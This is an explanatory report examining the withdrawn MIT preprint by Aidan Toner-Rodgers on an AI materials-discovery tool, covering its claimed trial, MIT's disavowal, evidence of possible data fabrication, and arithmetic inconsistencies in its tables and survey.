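# Aidan Toner-Rodgers' reported findings on unequal gains and scientists' job satisfaction

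## The paper, the experiment it described and its withdrawal

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a second-year PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated a paper titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a randomised trial of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large US company that he did not name. According to the paper, the tool made the scientists much more inventive on average, brought the largest gains to those who were already the best, and left a large majority less satisfied with their work.

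In May 2025 the university disavowed the paper in a statement titled *Assuring an accurate research record*, and arXiv, a public preprint archive, removed the paper. Its numbers are therefore only what Toner-Rodgers reported and are not evidence of how AI affects scientists, however often others have quoted them.

### The trial as Toner-Rodgers described it

The laboratory in the paper developed new materials for the company's products. Its scientists worked on metals and alloys (32% of them), biomaterials (25%), polymers (24%), and ceramics and glasses (19%). A material counted as "discovered" once the laboratory had entered it in an internal database of compounds fit for use in products. The typical scientist had a share in 0.56 new materials a year, or about one every 21 months.

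Toner-Rodgers divided the scientists' work into three steps. Idea generation meant designing candidate materials, for instance by reviewing known compounds and drafting preliminary structures. Judgment meant choosing which candidates to pursue, by analysing simulations or predicting from experience how a compound would behave. Experimentation meant making the chosen candidates and testing their properties. He wrote that the scientists logged their tasks in detail for administrative reasons, which gave him more than 1.6 million entries over four years. He said he used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 to sort them into the three steps.

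The tool automated much of idea generation. It was a set of graph neural networks, which represent a material as a network of atoms and bonds. Scientists entered the properties they wanted, such as a particular refractive index, and the model generated compounds that it predicted would have them. It did this by diffusion, adding noise to a structure and then removing it step by step until a new structure emerged. The model learned first from a large stock of known structures, then from the properties that mattered for a given application, and finally from the laboratory's own tests of its suggestions. Even the best models of this kind propose many unstable or otherwise useless compounds, so scientists still had to choose among the candidates and test them.

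After a short pilot, the rollout began in May 2022. The company was unsure what the tool would do and wanted to know whether to change its hiring and training, so it randomly assigned whole teams to one of three starting dates, about six months apart. The first wave had 404 scientists in 89 teams, the second 419 in 91, and the third 195 in 41, for a total of 221 teams. The records covered May 2020 to June 2024.

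The staggered start supplied the comparison. While the first wave had the tool and the others did not, the waiting teams showed what would have happened without it, and since chance alone decided who waited, the tool should account for any gap that opened up. Toner-Rodgers estimated that gap with a standard regression, which in words runs:

output of team *i* in month *t* = team effect + month effect + *δ* × (1 if the team already had the tool a set number of months earlier, otherwise 0) + error

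The team effect accounts for lasting differences between teams, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all teams at once. The remaining term, *δ*, is the average effect of the tool. On this basis, the paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The gains in materials and patents reportedly appeared after five or six months, and the gain in prototypes after more than a year.

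The timing of the rollout is a problem for these averages. The waves were about six months apart, so the third would have received the tool around May 2023, and from then on every team had it. Yet the averages describe the last five months of the records, February to June 2024, and the rise in prototypes also came after every team had the tool. By then, the regression can only compare teams that had used the tool for longer with teams that had used it for less time. That comparison gives the effect of AI against no AI only if the tool affected every wave at the same pace and with the same strength. Toner-Rodgers wrote that newer estimators, which drop that assumption, gave similar results, but those estimators also need teams without the tool. A referee could have raised this problem, which is most serious for the 17% rise in prototypes, without doubting that the data were real.

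### From the first doubts to the withdrawal

Few readers raised concerns about the paper at first. Two MIT professors whom it thanked in a footnote, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and the leading labour economist David Autor, championed it, and it was under submission to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with questions about the paper's "academic integrity".

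Dugan and Lahart reported Elkan's reasons for doubt in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in November 2025. The technology sounded too good to him for the date at which the company had supposedly deployed it. He knew of only two US materials companies that employed scientists in large numbers, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep quiet about so many new materials. A company with software this valuable "should be boasting about it", he told the newspaper. These reasons proved nothing about the data, but Elkan did not need to see the data to think of them. He needed only some knowledge of machine learning and the industry, and the paper's early audience was mostly economists.

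Acemoglu and Autor looked into the matter and took it to MIT's Committee on Discipline, which opened a confidential review in early February. Meanwhile, Toner-Rodgers kept promoting the paper. On 5 March, according to Dugan and Lahart, he presented it at an online workshop of the Materials Research Society.

MIT's statement of 16 May 2025 centred on a letter from the committee to arXiv. The committee wrote that the university had "no confidence" in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data or in the veracity of the research, and that the paper's presence on arXiv might violate the archive's code of conduct. MIT had directed the author to request a withdrawal, but he had not, so the university asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. MIT did not name the author in the statement but said that he "is no longer at MIT".

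MIT did not publish the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. In its statement, the university did not say that Toner-Rodgers invented the data, and it did not set out the allegations or the evidence. It also did not identify the company, rule out that one existed, or explain how he came to leave. MIT came closest to a public verdict when it described its request to arXiv as a step "to mitigate the effects of misconduct". The study may have been fabricated, but people who write that MIT found this are claiming more than the university said publicly.

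In a joint statement in the same document, Acemoglu and Autor wrote that their concerns had grown over time and that they shared MIT's lack of confidence in the data and the research. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it. They concluded that its findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics".

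arXiv then took the paper down. Its reasons survive in an editor's note that the magazine The Atlantic attached to an interview with Toner-Rodgers, The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025): "concerns about the validity of the data and incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements". An institutional review board is the committee that has to clear research on human subjects before it starts. That second reason stands whether or not the data were real, since a survey of several hundred employees and a record of their working hours would ordinarily need such clearance.

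### The missing company

Dugan and Lahart asked the two companies that Elkan had thought might have run the reported trial. Corning and 3M both told them that they had not rolled out the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

On 31 January 2025, less than four weeks after Elkan's email, Corning had filed a complaint about the domain corningresearch.com with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that settles disputes over internet domains. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain. He never answered the complaint, and Corning won the domain. The owner of such a domain can send email that seems to come from the company. No public evidence shows that he did so, but it is hard to think of an innocent use for the domain.

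The Journal's reporters also obtained two early drafts. The number of teams of scientists fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft and the final paper. The share of idea generation attributed to AI fell from more than three-quarters in the April draft to 57% in the September one. The company supposedly randomised by team, so the number of teams is the number of units in the experiment, a basic fact about the trial. Figures do change between drafts, and stricter inclusion rules will remove some teams, but the exclusions mentioned in the final paper, of new hires and a "small number" of people who changed teams or roles, would not account for the loss of 200 teams.

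Dugan and Lahart reported that Toner-Rodgers gave a different explanation in a WhatsApp message to other students in May 2025. He maintained that he had worked with real data from a large materials company. When the company wanted to pull out, he wrote, he faked a data-use agreement instead of abandoning the paper, "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty on my part". He did not respond to the Journal's requests for comment. If his account is true, the results could be sound even though the agreement was fake. That would explain a forged document and MIT's doubts about the provenance of the data, but not the two team counts or MIT's doubts about reliability and validity. The data would also have to come from a company other than Corning or 3M, unless those companies' denials are false.

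Ben Shindel, a blogger with a background in materials science, considered whether there is a plausible third company in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, published in The BS Detector on the day of MIT's statement. Very few US companies could put more than a thousand researchers on materials discovery alone, and fewer still would spread them so evenly over fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys. Shindel considered four candidates, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, and found none of them a good fit, mainly because of the 32% in metals and alloys. He argued that even in companies of that size only a small fraction of researchers work on discovery, and that real companies don't have hundreds of similarly sized teams that do similar tasks and track the same measures. He also asked why a company would run a randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results, anonymously, to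 a student at the start of a PhD.

Shindel inferred that the data were "entirely fabricated", though he granted that he would look foolish if a real laboratory turned out to have supplied them. He was suspicious that nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, but a large trial of a powerful tool could produce that. His objections to the materials science are harder to answer. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have scored the novelty of each new compound by comparing its atomic structure with more than 150,000 known ones. This computation is demanding even for specialists, and he was the sole author and gave little detail on how he did it. Shindel found the spread of scores "eerily similar" to a chart in an earlier paper on the novelty of drugs, which Toner-Rodgers cites, and saw no reason why alloys and ceramics should follow the same pattern as drugs.

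The paper's figures raise a related difficulty. The novelty scores apply only to crystals, solids whose atoms sit in a regular repeating order, which Toner-Rodgers said made up 64% of all materials in the sample. Metals and ceramics are typically crystalline. But only 51% of the scientists worked on metals, ceramics and glasses together, glasses are not crystals, and metals had the lowest rate of discovery of the four classes of material. By a rough count, at least one new material in eight would therefore have to be a crystalline polymer or biomaterial. The passage on the novelty measure also refers to "the inorganic compounds in my setting", although a quarter of the scientists worked on polymers, most of which are organic. A real laboratory might have some odd explanation for these discrepancies, but an author who had never seen the materials could easily introduce them by accident.

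In April 2026, Brunet (2026) reported in *23 More Academic Scandals*, a personal newsletter, that the *Journal of Development Economics* had retracted an earlier article that Toner-Rodgers co-authored. According to the notice as Brunet quotes it, the corresponding author, identified by the initials FLF, advised that key results "cannot be independently verified". The article appears to be Friedt and Toner-Rodgers (2022), *Natural disasters, intra-national FDI spillovers, and economic divergence*, a study of foreign investment in India whose corresponding author is Felix L. Friedt of Macalester College. The quoted notice contains no accusation that anyone invented data. It has no direct bearing on the AI trial, except that a co-author with a strong interest in defending the earlier article could not vouch for its results.

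## The claim that the best scientists gained most

Dugan and Lahart saw the revelatory part of the paper as its reported finding that most of the benefit went to the scientists who were already the most successful. Several earlier studies of language models had found the opposite, with weaker workers gaining most. Toner-Rodgers also explained in detail why the best scientists pulled ahead. The logic of that explanation can be valid even though MIT has disowned the data. But several of the numbers behind it are inconsistent with each other, which readers can check with simple arithmetic on the paper's own tables.

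### Gains from the bottom to the top

Toner-Rodgers ranked scientists by their initial productivity, meaning the materials they had discovered before they had the tool. He adjusted the ranking for type of material and application, because some compounds are easier to find than others. He took the result as a measure of ability because it rose with the standing of a scientist's graduate school and with years at the company, and because discovery rates persisted over time. He then divided the scientists into ten equal groups, or deciles, and estimated the tool's effect on each group.

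According to the paper, the bottom third of scientists gained little, while the output of the top tenth rose by 81%. Toner-Rodgers rounded this up to "nearly doubles" in the abstract. He also wrote that the 90:10 ratio, which compares a scientist at the 90th percentile with one at the 10th, more than doubled. He reported a similar pattern for patents and prototypes, and a weaker one when he compared teams, which differ less in productivity than individuals do.

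The decile results are compatible with the reported average gain of 44%, since the groups that gained most also produced most of the materials. The claim that the 90:10 ratio doubled is harder to accept. If the top tenth produces 81% more and the bottom tenth produces the same as before, the ratio between them grows by a factor of only 1.81. Any gain at the bottom makes the factor smaller, and for the ratio to double, output at the bottom would have to fall by almost a tenth. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the average of a decile and the output of the scientist at a given percentile are different measures. Scientists can change places in the ranking, and the spread within a decile can widen. Still, the doubling does not follow from the decile results, although Toner-Rodgers presented it as a consequence of them.

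A more basic difficulty is that scientists in this laboratory rarely discovered new materials. Before the tool arrived, the average scientist helped discover about 0.43 a year. The first wave of scientists had two years of records before they got the tool, so they averaged slightly less than one discovery each in that time. If discoveries came at random at these rates, more than a third of all the scientists would have had none before they got the tool. Differences in skill would make that fraction larger.

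The bottom third would then consist largely of people with a score of zero. The adjustment for material and application could still put them in some order, but it would mostly sort them by field. A percentage gain over zero is undefined, and so is a 90:10 ratio if the scientist at the 10th percentile has found nothing. Toner-Rodgers could have avoided this problem by smoothing the counts, but he described no such step for this measure. With about one discovery per person, he would also have had little evidence for his judgment that the rates reflected skill and not luck.

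### Judgment as the explanation

Toner-Rodgers attributed the unequal gains to judgment, the choice of which candidates to pursue. To show this he needed separate scores for each scientist's skill in judgment and in idea generation. (He left out experimentation, which he described as routine.) The ideal method would be to assign people to the two tasks at random. He instead used the division of labour within teams, where different people designed and judged each candidate and the mix changed from one material to the next. In words, his equation was:

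chance that a candidate works = average idea-generation skill of the people who designed it + average judgment skill of the people who assessed it + effects of the material's characteristics + error

A scientist would get a high score for judgment if the candidates they picked kept succeeding, no matter who had designed them. Assessing a compound can't change whether it works, so the equation makes sense only for candidates that a team went on to test.

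The method needs two assumptions. The first is that nobody steered particular scientists towards easy or hard materials. Toner-Rodgers wrote that teams handed out work through a queue, so assignments depended mostly on who was available. The second is that scientists' skills add up, which rules out pairs who work unusually well together. He reported that the scores agreed with the scientists' ratings of themselves and with the subjects of their dissertations and articles. He also reported a moderate correlation of 0.42 between the two skills.

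He then estimated how much each skill changed the tool's effect. An increase of one standard deviation in judgment reportedly added 14.8 percentage points to the gain from AI, compared with 3.5 points for idea generation. In a bell-shaped distribution, a scientist one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84% of colleagues. Toner-Rodgers concluded that judgment explained more than 80% of the difference in gains between more and less productive scientists.

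The table behind these figures is seriously inconsistent with the average gain of 44% reported elsewhere in the paper. Toner-Rodgers scaled both skills so that the average scientist scores zero, so the coefficient on access to AI is the effect for a scientist of average skill. That coefficient is 0.0015, which is practically zero, and it barely changes when he adds controls.

The units are also unclear. Toner-Rodgers defined the outcome as the number of materials a scientist discovers per month, but he read the coefficient of 0.148 as 14.8 percentage points rather than as a number of materials. The average scientist found 0.56 materials a year, or about 0.047 a month, so 0.148 extra materials a month would be about three times the average output. The coefficients might also be yearly figures. The conversions below use the yearly average of 0.56.

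| Unit of the coefficients | One standard deviation more judgment (0.148) | Access to AI at average skill (0.0015) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a scientist's output | 14.8 percentage points | 0.15% |
| Materials a month | about 320% | about 3% |
| Materials a year | about 26% | about 0.3% |

No row has both the 14.8 points and a gain close to 44% for the average scientist. A 44% gain falls within the margin of error only if the unit is materials a month. But in that case, a scientist one standard deviation below average in judgment would discover a negative number of materials after getting the tool. The appendix has some evidence that the unit is materials a year. The tool's average effect there is about 0.2 materials, roughly 47% of what a scientist found in a year before AI. But 0.2 is also more than a hundred times the 0.0015 in the skill table.

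Perhaps 0.0015 is a misprint and the average scientist did gain 44%. A scientist one standard deviation below average in both skills would then gain 44 − 14.8 − 3.5, or about 26%, which is hard to reconcile with the whole bottom third gaining so little.

These inconsistencies mean that the tables can't all be right as printed, and the skill table is the main statistical support for the claim that judgment decided who gained. They do not by themselves prove that Toner-Rodgers made up the data. A student with real data can mislabel a unit or paste the wrong column into a table, and a careful forger could produce perfectly consistent tables by simulating a whole dataset.

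### The search model

The theory behind the claim is more credible than the numbers. Toner-Rodgers adapted it from a model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. They treated innovation as a search through a huge set of possible designs, such as all the small molecules that might bind to a target protein. Testing a design costs money, so the innovator first ranks the designs by their predicted chance of success and then tests them in order. The search ends at the first success, or earlier if the next test would cost more than it is expected to yield.

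Toner-Rodgers kept the ranking and the stopping rule but let the search continue past the first success, since a laboratory can use more than one new material. Write θₖ for the chance that the candidate in place *k* of the ranking works, and *c* for the cost of a test as a fraction of what a success is worth. The scientist goes on testing as long as θₖ is at least *c*. If the last candidate worth testing is in place *K*, then:

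expected discoveries = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K

He called the series of θ values the discovery curve. A scientist with perfect judgment tests all the good candidates first, so the curve starts at 1 and drops to 0 once they run out. A scientist who tests at random has a flat curve, because every position in the testing order has the same chance of success.

AI does a different step in each version of the model. In the original, a predictive model ranks the candidates, and its predictions may come from people, AI or both. Better predictions lead to more successes with fewer tests, so an AI that predicts well could make up for a scientist's weak judgment. In Toner-Rodgers's version, AI supplies the candidates and the scientist ranks them. AI raises the share of good candidates, which lifts the curve, but it also makes candidates harder to tell apart, which flattens the curve and makes skill at ranking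 more valuable. The conclusion that AI favours the best scientists therefore depends on which step AI takes over, and a tool that ranked candidates well could have the opposite effect.

An invented example shows how an AI tool can create a gap between two equally productive scientists. Before AI, each tests 4 of their own designs and finds 2 viable materials. The tool then gives each of them 10 candidates, of which 5 are viable, but these are harder to rank than their own designs. Each can still run only 4 tests. The first scientist can no longer tell good candidates from bad, so they test at random and expect to find 4 × 0.5 = 2 viable materials, the same as before. The second still ranks well and picks 4 viable candidates, twice as many as before.

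The example's result depends on the share of viable candidates and the limit of 4 tests. If 7 of the 10 candidates were viable, the scientist who tests at random would expect to find 2.8 and would gain from AI. With only 3 viable, the expected number would fall to 1.2. The formal model has no limit on tests. There, a scientist facing a flat curve at 0.5 would test all 10 candidates as long as a test cost less than half of what a success is worth, and would find all 5 viable materials. Poor judgment would waste money on false positives, candidates that turn out to be useless, but would not reduce the number of discoveries. Weak judges would find fewer materials only if the laboratory had limited capacity for testing. Agrawal and colleagues stressed a related point in 2023, that AI may bring little gain unless innovators also invest heavily in testing.

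Toner-Rodgers reported that the laboratory's records matched his version of the model. With AI, a larger share of tested candidates proved viable, but the curve fell less steeply. For the weakest quarter of judges, it became essentially flat and stayed so for as long as he followed them, meaning that their order of testing was no better than chance. The strongest quarter also did no better than chance in the first five months, then improved quickly. They eventually tested fewer candidates than the weakest quarter and found more viable materials.

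He also reported a test of the stopping rule. If scientists stop when a further test is no longer worth running, the last candidate they test should have about the same chance of success with AI as without it. He wrote that this held overall but failed for the scientists with the weakest judgment, who may have tested every suggestion within some subset. These results are coherent and fit the theory, but someone inventing data with the theory in mind would produce the same pattern.

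### Domain knowledge

Toner-Rodgers wrote that some scientists ranked the tool's suggestions much better than others because of their domain knowledge, meaning expertise in a particular class of materials. He reported that scientists in the top quarter of judgment were 3.4 times as likely as others to have published an academic article on the material they worked on. In a survey that 447 of the scientists reportedly answered, 88% found AI-generated candidates harder to evaluate than earlier ones. He attributed this to what scientists learn about a material's quality by designing it. In the top quarter of judgment, 62% said they could often spot a false positive without making the material, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter.

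In the survey, scientists also rated from 1 to 10 what helped them evaluate the suggestions. Those with better judgment gave higher ratings to their scientific training, experience with similar materials and intuition. Ratings for experience with similar AI tools did not differ in the same way, since hardly anyone had any. Toner-Rodgers found almost no correlation between judgment and either confusion about the tool or trust in it, and so ruled both out as explanations.

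Shindel wrote in The BS Detector that the chart of these ratings "makes no sense". He saw no reason why people with better judgment should give systematically higher numbers, and he found it contrived that three of the four ratings rose neatly while the fourth, which seemed least likely to matter, stayed flat. He was just as suspicious of a chart in which scientists with a comparative advantage in judgment shifted more of their working time to judgment, which he called "every economist's dream". His objection to the ratings is weaker than he made it sound, because people whose training helps them pick good candidates have good reason to rate that training as more useful than people who are guessing would. The neatness of the charts is suspicious, but it is weak evidence without the data.

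A more concrete problem is that the questionnaire in the paper's appendix includes the statement "all responses to this survey are anonymous", yet Toner-Rodgers wrote that he matched respondents to the researchers in his records. He could not have sorted their answers by judgment without doing so. The company could have given each scientist a coded identifier, but most respondents would not consider such answers anonymous.

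The general idea that AI makes human judgment more valuable is also the starting point of a later chapter by the three economists who built the original search model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), *AI in Science*. They assumed that human judgment would remain indispensable in parts of science, especially where data are sparse, but did not rule out that AI might eventually acquire it. In their model, the gains grow with the share of scientists who are expert in using AI, whereas Toner-Rodgers traced the differences in scientists' gains to their knowledge of materials. A laboratory would hire and train different people depending on which account it accepted.

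### The dismissals

Toner-Rodgers wrote that the laboratory responded to the increased value of judgment by changing whom it employed. In June 2024, the last month of his records, it reportedly dismissed 3% of its researchers, and 83% of those dismissed were in the bottom quarter for judgment. It hired more people than it lost. He argued that his estimates might therefore understate AI's long-run effect, because the company was replacing weak judges with stronger ones. But he also wrote that he had no information on the new hires' abilities, so his data could not show that they had better judgment.

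Three per cent of 1,018 scientists is about 31 people, and 83% of those is about 25, or roughly a tenth of the bottom quarter. This is consistent with the risk Toner-Rodgers reported for that group, which was nearly 10%, against less than 2% for everyone else. His sample is puzzling, because he said he had kept only scientists who stayed at the company for the entire period and had removed those who changed teams or roles, yet his chart of the dismissals covers people whom the company fired or reassigned. He may have applied these rules only up to May, since he left June out of his main analysis, but he did not say so.

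Shindel thought the episode too convenient to be real. In The BS Detector he pointed out that the layoffs came just late enough to leave the main analysis untouched, yet still gave the theory a supporting example. Companies do restructure after they adopt new technology, so the timing could be a coincidence. Even if the layoffs happened, they would be poor evidence that the company was selecting for judgment. The judgment scores were Toner-Rodgers's own estimates. By his account, the scientists with weak judgment also discovered least once the tool arrived, so dismissing the least productive researchers would have produced much the same chart.

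## The claim that work shifted to judging and became less satisfying

Toner-Rodgers attributed the scientists' reported unhappiness to the same change in tasks that supposedly made judgment so valuable. Once they had the tool, they spent much less time designing materials and much more time assessing designs produced by a model. He drew his evidence for the change in tasks mostly from the laboratory's activity logs and his evidence for the unhappiness entirely from a survey.

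### The change in tasks

Each log entry consisted of a date, a duration and a description of the work. Claude 3.5 sorted the 1.6 million entries using a prompt that described the three steps and a fourth category, "other", and asked for a certainty score from 1 to 10. Toner-Rodgers dropped entries that scored below 3. He wrote that he had first given the model further training (fine-tuning) on 2,000 entries classified by hand in consultation with the scientists. In the survey, he also asked the scientists how they divided their time, and he presented their answers as confirmation.

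| Share of research time | Logs, before AI | Logs, with AI | Survey, before AI | Survey, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea generation | 39% | under 16% | 36% | 13% |
| Judgment | 23% | 40% | 26% | 35% |
| Experimentation | 37% | 44% | 42% | 47% |
| Total | 99% | about 100% | 104% | 95% |

Total research hours reportedly stayed the same, so according to the logs, scientists spent about 74% more time on judgment than before. In the paper, they also spent more time making and testing materials, which took up almost a third of the time they saved on design. Some retellings got this wrong. The Asia Business Daily, in *Scientists Working with AI Say "Only the Fun Parts Were Taken Over by Robots"*, wrote that AI had completely automated both the design of new formulas and the experiments.

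The survey's three shares of time before AI add up to 104%, which is impossible if people divided their time correctly, and rounding can't account for the excess. The shares should normally total less than 100%, because the questionnaire also had a fourth category, "other". Careless answers could explain this, since people often give percentages that don't add up to 100% when a form lets them.

The sorting has weaknesses that any study of this kind might have. Scientists made 7.8 entries a week on average, so in a 40-hour week each entry would cover about five hours of work but get only one label. The categories were also inconsistent, since the paper's text and questionnaire count reviewing the literature on existing materials as idea generation, but the prompt put reviewing the literature on similar compounds under judgment. The prompt put "using generative models" under idea generation,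 so some of the remaining 16% may be time scientists spent running the AI tool.

The table of the model's error rates has a more serious problem. The prompt required the model to choose exactly one category for each entry. Every entry missing from its proper category must therefore turn up wrongly in another, and the two kinds of error must be equal in number. The printed miss rates run from 6% to 10%, which means 6 to 10 misses per 100 entries. The printed false positive rates, the share of entries from other categories that the model wrongly put into each one, are 8%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If the categories were equally large, that would give:

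false positives per 100 entries = 0.75 × (8 + 5 + 7 + 9) ≈ 22

No other mix of tasks brings this below 20. The rates can't all come from counting one set of sorted entries, though Toner-Rodgers might have miscalculated them from real entries. He also wrote that he tested the model on 1,000 entries it had not seen in training, while the note under the table refers to a "training set of 2,000 observations".

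In the abstract, Toner-Rodgers also reported that AI automated 57% of idea-generation tasks. That figure counts tasks, whereas the logs measure hours, and the two would match only if the automated tasks took as long as the others. If they did, idea generation would fall from 39% of research time to about 17%, slightly above the reported "less than 16%". In the section on tasks, he wrote only that the tool automated "a majority" of them and did not explain where the 57% came from. He also put the starting share of time spent on idea generation at nearly half in the introduction, instead of 39%.

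By the same rough conversion, the "more than three-quarters" in the April 2024 draft would leave less than 10% of research time for idea generation. A better way of sorting the logs could explain such a large revision, but there is no way to tell because neither figure has a stated method.

### The survey and its results

Toner-Rodgers wrote that he sent a 15-minute survey to all 1,018 scientists in May and June 2024 and received 447 replies, or 44%. That would be above the 35% median he cited for surveys in leading economics journals. According to Dugan and Lahart, he first presented the study on 4 June 2024, and the survey appeared only in later versions.

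Every scientist had access to the tool by the time of the survey, so there was no comparison group without it. Respondents had to remember how they had worked and felt before the tool arrived, about a year earlier for the third wave and two years earlier for the first. Toner-Rodgers acknowledged this and called the results descriptive. Even if the survey was real, it could show only that scientists blamed the tool for their lower satisfaction.

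Toner-Rodgers asked the scientists to rate how enjoyable their work was overall, as a result of the change in their productivity, and as a result of the change in their tasks. He grouped the answers by quartile of initial productivity. On a scale from −10 to 10, the change in tasks scored between −4.1 and −4.8 in every quartile. Higher output partly offset this, especially among the most productive, but 82% of the scientists still reported an overall decline in enjoyment.

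The least productive quarter of scientists were less satisfied even with their productivity, although their output had reportedly risen slightly. Toner-Rodgers attributed this to the company's promotion policy, which rewarded people for doing better than their colleagues. Scientists who improved a little while others improved a lot would have fallen behind.

Scientists' most common complaint about the new tasks was that their skills went unused (73%), followed by the work being less creative and more repetitive (53%). Some were also concerned about who got credit for discoveries (21%) or found the tool too complex (19%). One scientist reportedly praised the tool's performance but felt that "much of my education is now worthless".

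In the survey's questions about AI, scientists agreed more strongly than they remembered doing before that it would make their field more productive and change the skills it required. Their worry that AI would replace scientists in their field stayed about the same, and they were slightly less satisfied with their choice of field. The survey also asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that they planned to retrain. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the number who planned to retrain grew substantially, and put the rise at 71% in his introduction, but a 71% rise in the average score would not mean that 71% more people had such plans.

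Toner-Rodgers also concluded that scientists "did not anticipate" what the tool would do, but he did not ask them what they expected before they used it. People who have used a tool for a year or two don't reliably remember what they once expected of it.

The 82% covers fewer people than the abstract suggests. Only 425 of the 1,018 scientists answered the question about overall enjoyment, so 82% of them is about 350 people, or 34% of all the scientists. The figure for the whole laboratory could be anywhere from 34% to 93%, depending on how the others felt. *Workers who use AI are more productive at work* (Morse, 2024), a newsletter for the business magazine Fortune, nevertheless reported the figure as 82% of those who used the tool.

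### The hope that AI would take over tedious work

Toner-Rodgers presented his results as a challenge to the common expectation that AI would do the dull parts of a job and leave more time for the rewarding parts. He argued that earlier technologies were good at routine, programmable tasks, but that deep learning generates new designs from patterns in its training data, so it could automate the tasks scientists found most interesting. Morse quoted him as saying that a "key, creative part of the process was automated".

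Rohit Krishnan drew a similar lesson in his November 2024 essay *When we become cogs*. He compared the scientists to craftsmen displaced by the assembly line and to London cab drivers whose knowledge of the streets lost its value once everyone had maps on their phones. He thought society would gain, but the workers would become alienated unless they found fulfilment elsewhere.

The argument is plausible, and in an experiment described in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, people found a task less meaningful when they believed AI had done the creative part. But Toner-Rodgers did not ask scientists in his survey which tasks they enjoyed most. The closest he came was a box they could tick to say their tasks were "less creative". He combined that answer with "more repetitive", so it is impossible to tell from the 53% how many people complained about creativity.

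Nearly three-quarters of respondents said their new tasks wasted their skills, which is also hard to reconcile with Toner-Rodgers' claim that judging the tool's suggestions demanded deep knowledge of materials. They may have been thinking of their design skills, but he did not ask which skills they meant.

Scientists interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) were less sure that automating a central task must make people unhappy. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, compared the tool with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold largely solved a problem his field had worked on for years, which let researchers move faster on the harder question of what proteins do. "I think satisfaction is way up", he said. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested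 that the difference was autonomy, since the company's scientists had to carry out a machine's ideas, while academics are freer to decide how they use a new tool.

Romero was giving one person's impression of his own field, which has some value even if Toner-Rodgers's data were not real, but Listgarten was explaining a result that may never have occurred. After MIT's statement, Quanta Magazine kept the article's text and marked every reference to the study with an asterisk.

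Some retellings also made the unhappiness seem better documented than it was. Quanta Magazine wrote that Toner-Rodgers had relied on interviews with his subjects, although the paper describes a written questionnaire. Morse wrote that the scientist who felt their education was worthless had said so to The Wall Street Journal, but Dugan and Lahart's article in the Journal attributed the quotation to Toner-Rodgers' paper. If the scientist had spoken to the newspaper, that would have been independent evidence that the laboratory existed.

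### The questionnaire and the tables

The questionnaire's promise of anonymity is questionable, and its introduction reads as if the company had written it. The introduction refers to "our lab's future decisions about AI use" and mentions neither MIT nor a research study. Scientists who thought management would act on their answers might have exaggerated their complaints to influence its decisions, or hidden them to seem cooperative. Ethics boards exist partly to catch such problems, and arXiv considered this study's board requirements incomplete.

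The question about complaints was leading. It asked for the "primary reasons that the AI tool makes your tasks less enjoyable" and offered no option for people who enjoyed their tasks as much as before. The 73% and 53% are therefore unreliable measures of how widespread each complaint was. This is a common mistake in surveys and does not suggest that anyone invented the replies.

The satisfaction scores are harder to explain. The questionnaire asked scientists to rate their enjoyment from 1 to 10, a scale that can't produce a score of −4.1. Toner-Rodgers could have subtracted a score for the period before AI, but he never asked for one, and two such scores can't differ by more than 9 points. He could also have stretched the scale so that 1 became −10 and 10 became 10. The average answers about tasks would then have been between 3.3 and 3.7. But an original answer of 5.5 would become zero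 on the stretched scale, so everyone who answered 5 to mean "no change" would count as less satisfied. The 82% figure depends on the cutoff he used for "less satisfied", which he did not report.

The scale may also explain an earlier figure, the "44% reduction in satisfaction with the content of their work" that Krishnan quoted from the paper in *When we become cogs*. The December abstract has the 82% instead. The scores for the change in tasks centre on roughly −4.4, so Toner-Rodgers may have turned 4.4 points out of 10 into 44%. This is an inference, but the published survey could not have produced a true percentage reduction because it did not measure a starting level of satisfaction.

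The number of replies to each question is also odd. Three of the 23 questions invited people to type additional comments. Most people skip such questions, but the paper's table lists 428, 408 and 388 responses to them, nearly as many as for the multiple-choice questions around them. The table may count how many people reached each question rather than how many answered it. If so, fewer than 425 people could have answered the questions about satisfaction.

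The clearest contradictions are in the table that compares the 447 respondents with the 571 scientists who did not reply. The two groups make up the whole sample of 1,018, so their combined average should match the figure the paper gives elsewhere for all scientists.

| | Respondents | Others | Combined | All scientists, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at the company | 8.33 | 10.58 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
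| Age | 42.87 | 46.12 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| New materials a year | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Patent filings a year | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Prototypes a year | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share in the first wave | 43% | 40% | 41% | 40% |

Respondents and non-respondents had both, on average, been at the company longer than the supposed average for everyone. Their combined average age is about a year lower than the overall figure, which counts against the possibility that Toner-Rodgers measured their years of service at a later date. The figure for new materials matches exactly, which counts against the patent and prototype figures coming from a later, more productive period. According to the table, respondents also filed little more than half as many patents as non-respondents, which undermines his claim that they were representative in past performance.

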